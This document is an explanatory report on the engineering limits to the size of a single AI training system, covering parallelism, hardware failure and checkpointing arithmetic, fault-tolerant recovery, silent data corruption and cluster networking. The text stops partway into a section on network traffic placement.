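# Physical and Engineering Limits on the Size of a Single AI Training or Inference System

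## What counts as one AI system, and what could limit its size

Companies train and run large AI models on AI chips, which are processors built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A frontier model needs more memory and computing power than any one chip has, so developers connect many chips with a fast network into a cluster that runs a single job. These jobs have grown quickly since 2017, when the original Transformer, the design today's language models are based on, took 8 GPUs and 12 hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16,000 GPUs and around two months, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI.

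The more chips a system has, the more often one of its parts fails and the longer results take to reach every chip. The site (a single data center campus with one or more buildings) also has to draw more electricity and keep the supply steady. Spreading the job over several sites makes power easier to supply, but data must then travel farther. How much these difficulties matter depends on what the chips have to exchange and how often, which depends on how the model is trained.

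### One training step

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Training improves these predictions through a long series of near-identical steps. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, divides each step into four phases.

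In the forward pass, the tokens go through the layers in order. Each layer turns the numbers it receives, called activations, into new ones, and the last layer produces the predictions. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and computes each parameter's gradient, which measures how the prediction error would change if that parameter changed slightly. In the third phase, the system adds up the gradients from all the text in the batch, and in the fourth, it uses the sum to update the parameters.

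The batch size is the number of tokens processed between two updates, usually between one and ten million. GPT-3's was 3.2 million.

A single chip is enough to train a small model. Avesani and colleagues trained a model of GPT-2's size, about 128 million parameters, on one Nvidia L40S GPU. Its memory had room for 32,768 tokens at a time (a mini-batch), so a batch of 524,288 tokens required 16 forward and backward passes before each update. At 105,000 tokens per second, one step took about five seconds. A model ten times as large would need more than three years to train on a trillion tokens with the same GPU. Memory also limits model size. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes, and training needs several times that for gradients, activations and optimizer state.

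### Four ways to split the work

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. The replicas do not need to communicate during the forward pass. Before each update, an all-reduce operation sums the gradients from all replicas and gives each replica the result, so that they all apply the same change and stay identical. There is one gradient per parameter, so the amount of data they exchange grows with the size of the model but does not depend on how many tokens each replica has processed.

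That property limits how many chips can usefully share one batch. The condition appears in How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online textbook that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Suppose X chips share a batch of B tokens, and each chip performs C arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second and has a network bandwidth of W bytes per second. In the backward pass a chip spends about 4 FLOP per parameter on each of its B/X tokens, which takes 4B/(XC) seconds per parameter. The all-reduce takes about as long as sending each two-byte gradient twice, or 4/W seconds per parameter. Chips can compute while the exchange is under way, so the exchange costs no time as long as it is the shorter of the two:

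B / X > C / W

For Google's TPU v5p, C/W is about 2,550 tokens per chip, or 850 if the exchange uses all three dimensions of the chip's network. At 850 tokens per chip, a batch of 16 million tokens can keep about 18,800 chips busy. Adding more chips shortens the arithmetic but not the exchange. Developers can enlarge the batch to keep more chips busy, but beyond the critical batch size, more data per update brings sharply diminishing returns.

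Plain data parallelism also requires the whole model to fit on one chip, which limits it to about 9 billion parameters on a TPU v5p. Fully sharded data parallelism, a common variant, splits the parameters across chips and gathers each layer's parameters just before they are used. Avesani and colleagues put its traffic at about 1.5 times that of the plain method. How To Scale Your Model treats the extra traffic as negligible because the transfers overlap with the arithmetic of the forward pass. The two accounts are compatible, since overlapping transfers can increase traffic without adding much time.

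Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a consecutive block of layers. Each chip passes its activations to the chip that holds the next layers, and gradients return by the same route in the backward pass. Each message goes to just one neighbor, so the load on the network is light. However, chips sit idle while they wait for other stages to finish. In an eight-GPU example from Avesani and colleagues, one mini-batch takes 240 milliseconds to travel forward through the pipeline, and each GPU works for only 20 or 40 milliseconds of that time. Developers reduce this idle time, called the "pipeline bubble", by splitting the mini-batch into smaller pieces that follow one another through the stages.

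Tensor parallelism splits the work inside each layer. Every chip holds a slice of the layer's weight matrices and computes part of each product. The chips must then combine their parts before they can continue, whereas a data-parallel exchange can run in the background. In the standard form, combining the parts takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For the GPT-2-sized model on eight GPUs, the chips need an all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Developers therefore usually keep a tensor-parallel group inside one server, or within another set of chips with very fast links. How To Scale Your Model estimates that on TPU v5p chips, communication takes longer than arithmetic for most models once 8 to 16 chips share a layer.

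Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects one or a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so at each of these layers every chip sends its tokens' activations to the chips with the selected experts and receives the results. This communication pattern is called all-to-all. The traffic depends on the text, and if the router selects a few experts much more often than the others, it overloads the chips that hold them.

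Avesani and colleagues' worked examples all use eight chips and mini-batches of 32,768 tokens. The figure for expert parallelism assumes that each token goes to one expert and that tokens are spread evenly across the experts.

| Method | What travels | How often | Amount each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients of the whole model, among all replicas | Once per update | 256 MB |
| Pipeline | Activations forward and their gradients back, between neighbors | Once each way per mini-batch | 50 MB |
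| Tensor | Activations or their gradients, among the chips that share a layer | Four times per layer per mini-batch | 50 MB |
| Expert | Activations or their gradients, from every chip to every other | Four times per mixture-of-experts layer per mini-batch | 44 MB per chip |

Over the model's 12 layers, the tensor-parallel exchanges add up to 2.4 gigabytes per mini-batch, far more than the single exchange of gradients.

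Large runs combine these parallelism methods. Each method becomes harder to use as it spans more chips, but the cluster's size is the product of the number of chips each one spans, so using several methods moderately allows a larger cluster than relying heavily on one. Falcon-180B, for example, was trained on 4,096 GPUs, arranged as 64 replicas with 8 pipeline stages each and 8 tensor-parallel GPUs per stage. On TPU v5p chips, adding tensor parallelism to sharded data parallelism lowers the batch size needed from about 850 tokens per chip to about 100.

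Training of this kind is synchronous, meaning that all chips must finish a step and share their results before the next step starts. For questions of size, the chips that work in step on one job count as one system, because a single slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Chips depend less on one another in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and in inference, where a finished model runs for users.

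Even a tiny system loses time to synchronization. Avesani and colleagues trained the GPT-2-sized model on up to seven GPUs in separate machines, with slow links of 10 gigabits per second and the same amount of work for each GPU. The all-reduce took 15% of the step with two GPUs and 24.5% with seven. Seven GPUs processed 4.69 times as many tokens per second as one, about two-thirds of the sevenfold increase that perfect scaling would give. Those percentages are specific to that hardware and don't predict the figures for a modern cluster, but synchronization takes time at every scale.

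### Utilization and goodput

Engineers use two ratios to describe how much of a cluster's capacity goes into training. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that a running job achieves. Network delays and pipeline bubbles lower it. Goodput is the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps, after accounting for failures and restarts. When a chip fails, the run usually has to return to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and repeat the work done since. Repeating this work lowers goodput even if the chips run at high utilization.

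Together with the size of the run in total FLOP, the two ratios determine how long training takes:

duration = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × goodput)

How To Scale Your Model applies this arithmetic, without the goodput term, to training Meta's Llama 3 70B, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On 18,823 TPU v5p chips at 50% utilization, the run would take about 17 days. If failures and restarts took up a tenth of the time, it would take about 19 days. Adding chips shortens a run proportionally only if utilization and goodput hold steady as the cluster grows.

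### The largest job, the largest site and the whole project

The size of an "AI system" can mean the largest number of chips training one model in step, as a single job. It can also mean the size of the largest site, or all the compute that one project controls, including rented chips, for research, training and serving users.

A company's total computing capacity can be much larger than that of any single site. Analysts compare the two in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines by peak arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100 GPU. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic, with wide margins of error. The largest single site at that time was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic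 uses. Epoch AI estimated its capacity at about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40% of Anthropic's total. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can still differ in how large a synchronized job they can run, because the unit doesn't account for their networks.

Which site is largest depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that New Carlisle had the most electrical power for computing hardware in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts against 946 for SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first by computing capacity that month.

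The size of a site does not determine the size of a job, because a site can run many jobs at once for different users and a job can extend over several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were both trained in more than one data center.

The size of the largest job is the hardest of these quantities to observe, because technical reports on leading models often omit how the developer arranged the chips. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projected, by extending a past trend, that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years.

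Much of a project's compute goes to work other than its largest job. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments, and the rest went to final training runs.

### Hard ceilings, rising costs and delays

A hard ceiling is a size that a system cannot exceed with current technology and training methods, no matter how much money anyone spends. For example, every message between chips takes some minimum time, so a run with a fixed deadline can complete only a limited number of sequential steps.

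A constraint that gradually tightens with size lets the system grow, but each added chip contributes less than the one before. For example, when network bandwidth runs short, developers can still add chips if they accept lower utilization.

A delay changes when a system of a given size can exist. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin had the most planned power of any site Epoch AI tracked in November 2026, but it should reach its full 2,263 megawatts only in 2028.

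The boundaries between ceilings, costs and delays are not fixed. The ceiling that Epoch AI derived in 2024 from message times assumes a set length of training and an unchanged training method, and it changes if either of those does. A cost can stop growth well before any ceiling if nobody is willing to pay it. Where developers compete closely, a two-year delay may matter more than a ceiling that none of them will approach for a decade.

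Large AI systems may suffer from diseconomies of scale, meaning that the cost per unit of output rises with size. If they do, a leading AI project with ten times a rival's budget could buy ten times the chips and still get much less than ten times the useful training. Whether this happens depends on how strongly each limit acts at the sizes developers are now building, and on whether a leading project needs one giant system or can use its compute equally well in many smaller ones.

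## Hardware failures and the time lost recovering from them

Because one failed chip can stop a whole synchronous job, larger clusters stop more often, and each stop leaves more chips idle. Meta's engineers calculated that if the whole job restarted from its last checkpoint after every failure, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would spend less than half its time training.

### How often large clusters fail

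Suppose each chip, together with its share of the server and network, fails at random λ times per hour on average, independently of the others. A cluster of g chips then has gλ failures per hour on average, so the average time between failures is 1/(gλ). If each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a cluster of 16,384 chips has a failure about every three hours, a cluster of 100,000 every 30 minutes, and a cluster of a million every three minutes.

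Real clusters follow this rule fairly well. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) compared it with 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters with about 24,000 A100 GPUs in total. The rule matched the measured times to failure for jobs using between 32 and about 4,000 GPUs. But the larger cluster averaged 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, almost three times the smaller one's 2.34, although both used the same kind of eight-GPU server. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that the larger cluster's workloads put more strain on its GPUs. Rates also changed from month to month, for example when a driver bug appeared or a few servers developed bad network links.

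*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on that model family, contains the best-known record of interruptions in a single large run. During 54 days of training the 405B model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops for maintenance and configuration changes. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant manual intervention. Goodput stayed above 90%.

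Meta later published the same kind of data for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, twice as many as the Llama 3 run used. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for this job. The Llama 3 run had 3.8, at eight GPUs per server. The table breaks both rates down by cause, using the counts in the two papers.

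| Cause | Llama 3 405B: interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 32,000-GPU job: interruptions per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|
| All unexpected interruptions | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Faulty GPU, apart from its memory | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe bus | not listed | 0.41 |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Software bugs | 0.49 | 0.16 |
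| Server maintenance | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Silent data corruption | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Network switches and cables | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Most of the improvement came from the GPUs themselves, where failures fell by a factor of eight as Meta fixed specific faults and quickly isolated malfunctioning GPUs. High-bandwidth memory became the leading cause mainly because other causes shrank while its own rate fell only slightly. A single defect can also shift the totals, as in the new PCIe category, which came partly from a firmware bug that switched solid-state drives into read-only mode.

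At these rates, the 32,000-GPU job stopped about every 2.6 hours but still achieved a goodput of 95–97%, so each interruption wasted roughly five to eight minutes.

Newer chips do not seem to fail less often so far, though the evidence is thin. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, covers 63 servers with 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. The servers had 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers a day. The rate has a wide margin of error because there were so few failures, and a few of those were cases in which a server only slowed down. The next table scales each of these rates linearly to 100,000 GPUs.

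| Cluster | Interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | Interval implied at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's larger research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| 504 B200 GPUs (Lablup) | 4.9 | 23 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's smaller research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 2.34 | 49 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.3 | 50 minutes |

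Salpekar and colleagues give an interval of 18 minutes between failures for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, whereas scaling from their own 32,000-GPU job gives 50 minutes. They describe the 18-minute figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. If it is an estimate, it may rest on the failure rate of Meta's larger research cluster, which leads to almost exactly the same number. If Meta measured it, the 100,000-GPU cluster failed nearly three times as often per server as the 32,000-GPU job. That is plausible for a new system, because hardware usually fails more often in its first months of use. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper about training on newly introduced accelerators, describes frequent disruptions that existing alert systems often missed. A cluster of this size also needs extra layers of switches to join several buildings, which adds parts that can fail. Either way, 18 minutes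 is better read as a pessimistic figure for a mature cluster than as the interval to expect from any cluster of this size.

Network links in the Llama 3 run did much better than some published estimates assume. Switches and cables stopped that job 35 times in 21 million GPU-hours, or about once every 69 GPU-years. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between chips, repeats an estimate that assumes each link between a server and its switch lasts five years on average. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster would indeed have its first link failure within half an hour.

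### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure, but training pauses while the chips write them. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates the checkpoint frequency that best balances lost work against these pauses.

Let c be the length of the pause for each checkpoint and t the time between checkpoints. The pauses take up a share c/t of the run. Failures arrive at a rate of gλ, and each one wipes out half an interval of work on average, because it is equally likely to strike at any moment between two checkpoints. The share of time lost is therefore

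L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

A longer interval means fewer pauses but more repeated work. The total is smallest where its derivative, −c/t² + gλ/2, is zero, which gives

t = √(2c / (gλ))

At this interval, the pauses and the repeated work take equal time, and together they account for a fraction √(2cgλ) of the run. Engineers have used the formula since the 1970s.

For Llama 3 405B, a checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers per parameter, or 4.86 terabytes. Meta's storage system could write two terabytes per second, so a checkpoint took about 2.4 seconds. With a failure every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints is just under four minutes, and 2.1% of training time is lost. The loss grows with the square root of the number of chips, so with the same model and storage it would be about 5% on 100,000 GPUs and 16% on a million.

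Epoch AI puts the limit at the cluster size where the average time between failures equals the time it takes to write a checkpoint. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and 2.5 seconds per checkpoint, that is about 70 million GPUs. A more exact formula in the same article implies that a run of that size would still spend about 37% of its time on new work. The simple formula no longer holds there because several failures can occur between checkpoints.

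Writing checkpoints to the memory of other GPUs is faster than writing them to storage. In Epoch AI's example, each GPU sends its four gigabytes of state to four others in 0.32 seconds, which raises the breaking point to about 560 million GPUs. The job can then recover as long as one copy survives. If servers fail independently, each extra copy makes losing them all about three million times less likely, because a given server has about a one-in-three-million chance of failing during a ten-second step. A fire or a power outage can destroy all the copies at once, so operators still need occasional checkpoints in remote storage. Google used a version of this method for its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023), the company's report on them, describes a system that kept redundant copies of the model's state in memory and recovered directly from an intact copy.

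Both breaking points assume that a cluster of millions of GPUs would train a model no larger than Llama 3 405B. When Epoch AI let the model grow with the cluster and spread its checkpoint over the whole network, the limit rose to at least 94 billion GPUs. On this analysis, saving checkpoints will never limit the size of a cluster.

### The time a restart takes

The formula for L(t) counts the work that a failure destroys but not the time the cluster needs to get going again. If each restart takes R, the share of time lost becomes

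L(t) = c/t + gλ(t/2 + R)

R does not depend on the checkpoint interval, so it does not change the best interval. More frequent checkpoints also cannot reduce the added loss, gλR, which grows in proportion to the number of chips. For the Llama 3 run, Epoch AI estimated in passing that reloading the model's state into all 128 replicas would take about five minutes. With a failure every three hours, these restarts would add a loss of 2.8%, more than the 2.1% that its formula gives for checkpoints and repeated work combined.

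Kokolis and colleagues include restart time in their estimate of goodput, which they checked against real jobs. For a single job using 16,000 GPUs of Meta's larger research cluster, they expect a goodput of 70% with hourly checkpoints and 93% with checkpoints every five minutes. To reach 90% on 100,000 GPUs at the failure rate of the more reliable cluster, a job would have to both save a checkpoint about every two minutes and restart in about two minutes.

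Meta's restarts take much longer than that. When Salpekar and colleagues timed them at several cluster sizes, a restart on about 98,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, even after considerable work to shorten it. The time goes into four tasks:

- **Finding a replacement.** If the job hands back all its GPUs and asks the scheduler for a new set, this can take up to five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs on standby removes most of the wait.
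- **Reconnecting the network.** The GPUs communicate through a software library, Nvidia's NCCL, that has to know every member of the group in advance. After a failure they all have to set up their connections again. This took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, with a version of the library that Meta had already modified to start faster.
- **Loading.** Each server starts its training software, passes a health check and reads the checkpoint. This part barely grows with the size of the cluster.
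- **The first step.** The first training step takes several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one, because the software has to compile code and fill its queue of training data.

The time needed to reconnect the network grows fastest with system size. With six times as many GPUs, reconnecting took about 12 times as long, and failures become six times as frequent, so the share of time lost to reconnecting rises roughly 70-fold. These times are approximate because Meta could run only one test at each size.

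If a failure comes every 18 minutes and each restart takes 10, 8 minutes remain for training, so goodput is 8/18, or 44%. If failures come every 50 minutes, the rate suggested by the 32,000-GPU job, the same restart time gives a goodput of 80%. The uncertainty about the failure rate therefore affects goodput as much as the restart time does.

If each restart takes ten minutes, a system that fails every ten minutes has no time left to train. At Epoch AI's rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a system reaches this limit at 300,000 GPUs. Meta's figure of 18 minutes corresponds to one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours, which lowers the limit to 180,000 GPUs. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, the limit would be 500,000. These limits are hundreds of times smaller than 70 million because a restart takes ten minutes and a checkpoint only 2.5 seconds.

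This arithmetic treats failures as evenly spaced. Real failures come at random, so some gaps last much longer than ten minutes, and a run of this size would still make progress in those gaps. If failures are independent and one that strikes during a restart forces the restart to begin again, the cluster runs for a share e^(−gλR) of the time, or 37% at the supposed limit. Total work is proportional to g × e^(−gλR), which peaks at that limit, where gλR equals 1, so adding chips beyond 300,000 (or 180,000) would reduce the amount of training done. In practice the peak would come at a smaller cluster size, because restarts take longer on larger clusters.

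Ten minutes is also short by the standards of smaller operators. On the 504-GPU cluster that Lablup studied, software automatically retried failed jobs about every 11 minutes, but only 4 of 12 series of retries got the job running again. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual restarts.

### Training on while one replica recovers

Meta's answer to the 44% was to stop restarting the whole cluster. Its method, fault-tolerant hybrid-sharded data parallelism (FT-HSDP), makes use of the fact that replicas exchange only gradients. A failure stops the thousands of GPUs in its own replica, but the other replicas can do without that replica's share. Salpekar and colleagues describe the recovery for a cluster with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each:

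1. A GPU fails in the middle of a step. Its counterparts in the other replicas wait for its gradients. After 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step, they give up on it.
2. In each surviving replica, a lead GPU asks all the others whether they completed the exchange of gradients. If all of them did, the replica updates its parameters. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step. This is safe because none of its GPUs has changed any parameters yet.
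3. The surviving replicas agree on who is still healthy, set up the all-reduce again without the failed replica and continue with 11 replicas.
4. In the meantime, the failed replica swaps in standby hardware, reconnects its own GPUs and reloads its software. The others do not wait for it.
5. Once it is ready, the replica compares step numbers with the others. If they are about to train step 100, it copies the state from the end of step 99 out of their memory while they work. At the end of step 100, it contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the sum unchanged, and receives the same sum as all the others. After the update its parameters are identical to theirs, and from step 101 on it does its full share of the work.

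The zero gradient saves the most time. A training replica can skip the steps it missed, because the parameters it copies already include their whole effect. A database server that has been offline, by contrast, usually has to replay everything it missed, and the other servers may have to slow down until it catches up. The replica also loses no training data, because it resumes its own sequence of batches where it stopped.

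NCCL could not support this procedure because it cannot add or remove members during a run. Meta therefore wrote its own all-reduce, in which CPUs manage the connections and GPUs move and sum the data. In tests with up to 16 GPUs, it was about as fast as NCCL.

Using more, smaller replicas reduces the capacity lost to each failure, but each replica then has to hold the full state of the model in the memory of fewer GPUs. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved part of the state to the servers' main memory.

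For the gain in goodput, Salpekar and colleagues again assume a failure every 18 minutes and ten minutes to repair a replica. The whole cluster now stands still for only three of those ten minutes, and for the other seven it runs with 11 of its 12 replicas:

goodput = (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 14.4 / 18 = 80%

The fraction should clearly be 11/12, since there are 12 replicas and 11/12 gives the reported 80%. The paper prints it as 11/18, which would give 68%.

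The 80% figure is a calculation based on one short test. Meta trained a model with several trillion parameters on about 98,000 H100 GPUs in four buildings and deliberately shut down one replica. Before the shutdown, the fault-tolerance method did not slow the GPUs. After it, the remaining replicas stopped for about three minutes. Half of that time was avoidable, with 45 seconds caused by a mechanism that prevents sudden swings in power use and another 45 by a software bug. When the replica rejoined, the next step took about two minutes, which added 100 seconds of delay. The total measured delay was therefore about 4.7 minutes, and with that value the formula gives 72%. Meta has since fixed the bug and found a way around the power mechanism. If both changes work as expected, the total delay would fall to about three minutes, which is consistent with the 80% calculation.

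Detecting failures faster would reduce the delay further, because the 60-second wait would still make up about a third of what remains. Meta already has a diagnostic tool that traces a hanging job to the responsible server. It analyzes data from tens of thousands of GPUs in under five seconds, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures.

This test was too short to show whether models learn equally well when replicas keep dropping out and returning, so Meta studied that question on 256 GPUs with much smaller models. Each had three billion active parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. In the harshest tests, Meta removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps. Training became more uneven for a while, but the final error on the training data and scores on four sets of held-out text were indistinguishable from those of an undisturbed run.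 Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy replicas removed most of the unevenness. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that results on 256 GPUs may not carry over to 100,000, but hardly any company could afford to repeat the comparison at full size.

FT-HSDP raises the limit on cluster size but does not remove it. If each failure still halts the whole cluster for three minutes, the turning point moves from 180,000 GPUs to 600,000 at Meta's failure rate, and from 300,000 to 1 million at Epoch AI's. Halving that pause would double these numbers. Methods that rarely synchronize replicas, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, make each replica depend even less on the others.

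Google's training runs already have shorter interruptions. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on a later generation of models, describes a similar system for a run on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, spread over several data centers. When a group of chips fails, the system reconfigures the rest and continues at about 97% of full speed. Reconfiguring takes tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the job had to wait for healthy machines. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to reconfiguration, so speeding it up could recover only about three percentage points. The other half was lost in rare cases when the recovery mechanism itself failed.

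### Spare machines

All of these methods need healthy hardware to replace what has failed. The average number of servers out of service equals the number that fail per hour times the hours each repair or replacement takes. In a cluster of a million GPUs, or 125,000 servers, Epoch AI expects 20 server failures per hour. If each took a full day to fix, 480 servers would be out of service, or about 0.4% of the cluster. Spare servers can run low-priority work until the main job needs them.

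Smaller clusters may keep a larger share of their servers as spares. The cluster in Lablup's report kept 3 of its 63 servers as spares, or nearly 5%.

The share of spares needed also depends on how many chips go out of service together. If each fault removes k chips for a time T, the operator needs spares equal to a share kλT of the cluster, where λ is the failure rate per chip. This could matter for rack-scale systems such as Nvidia's NVL72, in which 72 GPUs share one very fast network. At Epoch AI's failure rate and with repairs that take a day, removing eight GPUs at a time requires spares equal to 0.4% of the cluster, while removing a full rack of 72 requires 3.5%. Operators may well be able to keep using the healthy part of a rack, which would put the true figure between these two. There is little public data on how often these racks fail in use, and the B200 GPUs in Lablup's report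 are in conventional eight-GPU servers instead.

Google has more experience with large replaceable blocks. Since 2021, it has built its TPU pods from racks of 64 chips, called cubes (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). Switches with tiny movable mirrors redirect the light in the optical cables between cubes, so operators can combine any set of healthy cubes into one network. A pod of Ironwood, the 2025 generation, has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes. If it runs four jobs of 2,048 chips each, they occupy 128 cubes, and the other 16 can replace any that fail.

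Without these switches, each job would need an unbroken block of neighboring chips. A job on 2,048 chips relies on 512 host computers. If each were available 99.9% of the time, all 512 would be available at once only 60% of the time.

Reported goodput has stayed high as Google's runs have grown. Jouppi and colleagues give 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for the larger Gemini 2.5 run.

Permanently removing bad machines can matter more than having many spares, because some machines fail more often than others. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. A defective server that returns to service too early can stop the same job repeatedly. Kokolis and colleagues describe a job on 1,024 GPUs that failed and restarted 35 times and, because it had high priority, pushed other jobs off the cluster 548 times.

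### Errors that nobody notices

Some faulty chips keep running and return wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It is dangerous in synchronous training because the all-reduce spreads a wrong number to every replica within seconds, and the next checkpoint may save the damage. To recover, the job has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the error, and that checkpoint could be hours old.

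Operators of large runs now have to expect such errors. Google expected one every week or two when it trained its first Gemini models, according to *Gemini*. Meta counted 6 during the Llama 3 run and 37, all from seven servers, in the 32,000-GPU job. In one of these cases, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion jumped to values above ten million. Finding the server responsible took several hours to several days each time.

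The most detailed data comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had about one per 1.5 million and the Llama 3 run had one per 3.5 million, so the three independently measured rates are within a factor of about two of each other. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident every 19 hours. If each took six hours to discover, the run would lose nearly a third of its time to repeated work.

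Testing the chips in advance misses many faulty ones. One of ByteDance's faulty GPUs trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. The error appeared only when the numbers in a matrix multiplication fell within a certain range. The manufacturer's diagnostic software takes hours to run and identified only two of eight machines known to be faulty. Another ByteDance paper, *SDCs in the Wild*, examines 23 defective GPUs and reports that standard tests miss more than 60% of them. Many of these faults developed with age, so a chip that passes every test on arrival can fail later.

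ByteDance checks results during training. Some checks use the fact that (AB)1 must equal A(B1), where A and B are matrices and 1 is a column of ones. The left side sums each row of the result that the GPU has just computed. The right side gives the same sums with much less computation, because it avoids multiplying the two full matrices. If the sums differ by more than rounding can explain, the system queues the calculation and repeats it when the GPU is idle in a pipeline bubble. Other checks need even less computation, because training often computes the same values twice to save memory, and the system only has to compare them. In production, the checks slowed training by 0.86%, and they missed one faulty GPU, as far as Lei and colleagues could establish with other tests.

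Google has built similar checks into its chips. Jouppi and colleagues report that Ironwood repeats randomly chosen calculations when part of the processor would otherwise be idle, without losing speed. The checks have found defective chips that had passed every other test, and the optical switches then take those chips out of service immediately.

Fast detection also shortens recovery. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected errors into training runs of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some errors disrupted training only briefly, while others changed the parameters permanently. When the system detected a suspicious update immediately, repeating one training step was enough to limit the damage.

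## The network inside a cluster

Even when nothing fails, a cluster loses time moving data between chips. The loss depends largely on how many layers of switches the data crosses, because each added layer increases delay and often leaves less bandwidth per chip.

### From the rack to the next building

GPUs within a server, or within a whole rack in some systems, communicate over dedicated links. Nvidia's version, NVLink, carries 900 GB/s in each direction per Blackwell GPU. To reach more distant chips, a GPU needs a network card, which typically carries 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, one-eighteenth of NVLink's rate. *Zero-SM NCCL* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives both bandwidths.

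Meta's network for training its Llama 4 models has three layers of switches in each building. The first connects the GPUs in a rack, the second joins racks into a zone, and the third joins the zones. Direct links connect the top layers of nearby buildings, forming a single network for more than 100,000 GPUs. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) report in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* how latency, the time a message takes to arrive, grows with each layer.

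| Path between two GPUs | Switches on the path | Latency relative to the same rack |
|---|---|---|
| Same rack | 1 | 1 |
| Different racks in one zone | 3 | 7 |
| Different zones in one building | 5 | 15 |
| Different buildings | 6 | 30 |

Latency rises faster than the number of switches a message crosses, partly because the cables between distant machines are also longer. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber, and faster switches can't reduce that delay.

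Bandwidth shrinks toward the outer layers because full speed everywhere would require many more switches and cables. In the Llama 3 network, oversubscription between zones was 1:7. If all the GPUs in a zone sent data to other zones at once, each would get about 7 of its 50 GB/s. Meta lowered the ratio to 1:2.8 for Llama 4, which raised each GPU's share to about 18 GB/s, and used the same ratio between buildings.

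### Where each kind of traffic goes

Engineers assign the parallelism methods to layers according to how often the chips must communicate and whether they can keep computing in the meantime.

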